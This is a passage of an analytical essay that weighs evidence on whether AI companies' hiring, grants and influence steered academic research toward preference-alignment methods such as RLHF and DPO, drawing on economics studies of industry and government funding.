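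In *How Local Industry R&D Shapes Academic Research*, Sohn (2021) studied established agricultural companies that took up genetic engineering in the 1980s. Universities within 50 miles of their research headquarters went on to produce about 28.5 percent more industry-relevant research than matched universities elsewhere, and the effect was stronger for major cash crops. Papers written jointly with local companies seemed to be an important part of the explanation, so direct contact may have mattered more here than in Xia's data.

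These percentages also show how much research would have happened anyway. If a firm's arrival raises the number of relevant papers by 19.7 percent, scientists write about 20 more papers for every 100 they would have written regardless. The firm therefore accounts for 19.7 out of 119.7 papers, or 16 percent of the total. The same calculation for Sohn's result gives 22 percent. In both cases, roughly four-fifths of the research relevant to companies would have happened without them nearby.

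The share for preference alignment could be higher or lower. Xia's study was still a working paper in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Xia's website, and patents are a better guide to what a drug company wants than to what an AI laboratory wants. A comparison between places also misses any influence that reaches both equally. A student in Ohio could read about salaries at OpenAI as easily as a student in San Francisco, so the comparison might miss most of the effect of hiring.

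Post-training research shows a hint of a local effect. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and nearby Stanford and Berkeley produced Alpaca, Vicuna and DPO. But those two universities were already among the strongest in AI and would probably have taken up any exciting new subject quickly. A fair test needs an equivalent of Xia's losing counties, such as a city where an AI company almost opened a laboratory. Another test would compare students about to enter the job market with tenured professors in the same department. If jobs were the main attraction, the students should have moved towards preference research more than the professors did.

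### Researchers outside the channels

Energy research provides a cleaner comparison. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) matched scientists who had won grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who had not. As measured by the text of their papers, the winners' research moved closer to the subject of the grant after the award than the matched scientists' research did.

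The largest change in research topics came from ARPA-E, an energy programme that deliberately recruits scientists from other fields. General calls for proposals had less effect. By analogy, OpenAI's Fast Grants were better designed to change topics than credits that a researcher could spend on almost anything, because the grants welcomed newcomers to a specific set of problems.

This kind of comparison is harder for hiring, because nearly every AI researcher knew about the jobs. Some were less likely to be drawn by them, including professors who did not want to leave and students whose visas tied them to a university. If their work turned towards preferences as quickly as everyone else's, jobs could not have been the main reason. The large counts of conference papers do not record which authors were in these groups.

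Computer vision is an imperfect comparison field because its researchers were responding to the same events as alignment researchers. They had less immediate use for RLHF, but they knew about ChatGPT, many had the skills to move into language models, and some applied preference methods to images.

The source of funding can affect what happens to research even when the topic stays the same. *The Color of Money*, by Babina, He and colleagues, found that a higher share of federal funding led to fewer patents. It relied on the fact that federal programmes in narrow fields grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to any one researcher's ideas, and that specialists get more federal money when their field's programme grows. The data covered more than 235,000 people at 22 universities between 2001 and 2016, according to NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes*. A company grant could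 therefore influence whether a group keeps a method open or protects it, even if the grant did not influence the group's decision to study preferences.

### Applicants who narrowly missed a grant

People who apply for a grant are already interested in its subject, so comparing winners with everyone else exaggerates the grant's effect. A better comparison is with equally good applicants who lost. Myers found such applicants in the NIH's records, where some proposals of equal quality had different chances of success only because of budget limits unrelated to the research.

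The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, so the money increased both the amount of research and its concentration on the chosen subject. Both effects faded after four to five years, which is about the length of a doctorate. A student who joined the laboratory during those years could build her whole early career on a topic that her supervisor later dropped.

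The companies already have the records to repeat this test. Microsoft received close to 400 proposals for one call and must have ranked or at least sorted them. It could compare the later papers of applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, and publish the result without naming anyone. OpenAI could do the same for the Fast Grants.

The samples might be too small to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose a company followed 50 narrow winners and 50 narrow losers for three years, and 60 percent of the winners but only 40 percent of the losers went on to publish about preferences. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. Several companies would have to combine their records to get a useful answer.

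Even a perfect study of grants would not show how hiring affected research topics. Companies also have more informative lists, of people they almost hired or almost took as interns. Comparing applicants who narrowly missed an internship with those who narrowly got one, for example, could show whether a summer at a company changed what students worked on afterwards. It could not show whether hoping for an internship had changed their topics earlier, because both groups had hoped for one.

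### What researchers say

Gururaja and colleagues used interviews to describe how topics spread in language processing. After an important paper, many researchers quickly apply its method to new tasks, which interviewees called "following the bandwagon" or picking the low-hanging fruit. Once the easy results run out, people turn to the method's flaws, such as bias or inefficiency, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. The same thing happened after Google released BERT in 2018. By 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the field's main archive cited it.

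This pattern could have led academics to write hundreds of DPO papers even if no company had been hiring. Hiring may still have played a role, since firms were also competing for AI researchers during the BERT years. Some interviewees said they had taken on easy projects early in their careers to hedge against riskier ones, and others thought raising benchmark scores was important for advancing a career. These motives are hard to separate from wanting to be employable.

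The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, too early to capture most of the response to ChatGPT. Most interviewees worked in North America. All had at least three relevant publications, which excluded most new doctoral students, the group whose choice of topics the job market was most likely to affect.

The 2022 Metasurvey had many more respondents, but its questions were about the state of the field. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reports that 82 percent of them expected industry to produce the most widely cited research. Many also worried that private firms had too much influence. These opinions don't show whether industry affected what respondents studied, because a researcher could hold both and still choose her topic freely, or follow industry's lead without noticing.

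Blandinières and Pellens looked more directly at academics' own choices, using 1,331 responses to a 2011 survey of German professors in medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, including mathematics and computer science. When industry's share of a professor's funding was 10 percentage points higher, the professor was 4 percent more likely to choose topics for their potential for knowledge transfer and 8.3 percent more likely to see industry as an important sponsor of new topics. Professors with more industry money were also less likely to choose a topic because it interested the scientific community. These results do not show that the money changed professors' choices, because those who already liked practical problems may have attracted more company money.

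In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics a hypothetical grant, varied its terms at random and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Students have even less security than untenured professors, which may help explain why they would choose a safe, marketable subject over an uncertain one. Answers about a hypothetical grant are only a rough guide to how people would use a real one.

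All these methods depend on people knowing their own reasons and being willing to give them. Most of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees looked down on easy, obvious projects, so they had some motive to make their own choices sound nobler. A student may also find it more respectable to say that she cares about alignment than that she wants a job at Anthropic. If she has several reasons at once, she may not know whether she would have chosen the same topic without one of them.

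### Whether firms have captured the research agenda

Some critics argue that companies control AI research so heavily that academics are effectively working on the companies' problems. Aitken and colleagues use the term "corporate capture" for when private industry uses its influence to affect the direction or findings of research. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* reports that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers.

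To measure this dependence, Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a major language-processing conference. Of these, 87 used at least one model that someone else had already trained, and companies had made nearly all of those models. The 87 included 43 of the 50 academic papers. Companies had also produced most of the recent datasets and earlier results that the papers relied on.

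They calculate that this is at least three times the reliance on industry one would expect, given that 13.3 percent of papers in the field's archive in 2022 had a company author. That comparison is too harsh, because 44 percent of papers in their own sample, where they checked every affiliation by hand, had a company author. Against that baseline, a modest majority of company-linked citations is not very surprising, though the dependence on companies' trained models is real by either standard.

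Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, think the success of language models has made research too uniform. If one approach seems to solve everything, few people have a reason to develop alternatives, and researchers may miss gaps in their knowledge. Rogers and Luccioni also object to the routine use of closed commercial models in academic papers, because it means researchers help a company improve its product for free and often pay for access with public grants.

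None of this proves that firms changed what academics wanted to study. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that, without evidence of intent or a counterfactual, capture is extremely difficult to distinguish from a collaboration that benefits both sides.

Academics and companies may want to know the same things. A professor who studies how people's judgements can guide a machine would have found RLHF interesting regardless of who had made it work. In the German survey, 83 percent of the professors who chose topics for their potential for knowledge transfer also chose them to contribute to scientific debate. A company that pays such a professor gets research it wants without having to persuade her to change topics.

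Companies can also expand what academics are able to do. *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010) summarises James Evans's research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists use as a standard research subject. Evans found that industry could encourage new discoveries by disrupting academic science's conservative habits. In language processing, some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that shared software had cut the time new students need to get started from six months to a few weeks. But the same tools pull students towards the same few methods, so this is a better response to the complaint about resources than to the complaint about uniformity.

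University research has also changed how companies train their models. Less than a year after the Stanford group published DPO, Meta was using it to train Llama 3. Company researchers also built on it in the self-rewarding, CPO and KTO papers.

The adoption of DPO is limited evidence of academic independence, because academics would also have produced methods that companies wanted to use if companies had completely captured university research. The Stanford group chose its own solution, but it was addressing the instability and computational demands of a procedure that OpenAI had made famous.

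Earlier work on learning from preferences is better evidence about whether firms' demand changed what academics studied. Akrour and co-authors published on the subject years before OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the approach, when no company was paying high salaries for people who could train chatbots this way. Firms took up a subject that academics had already chosen, though their later demand may have brought many more academics into it.
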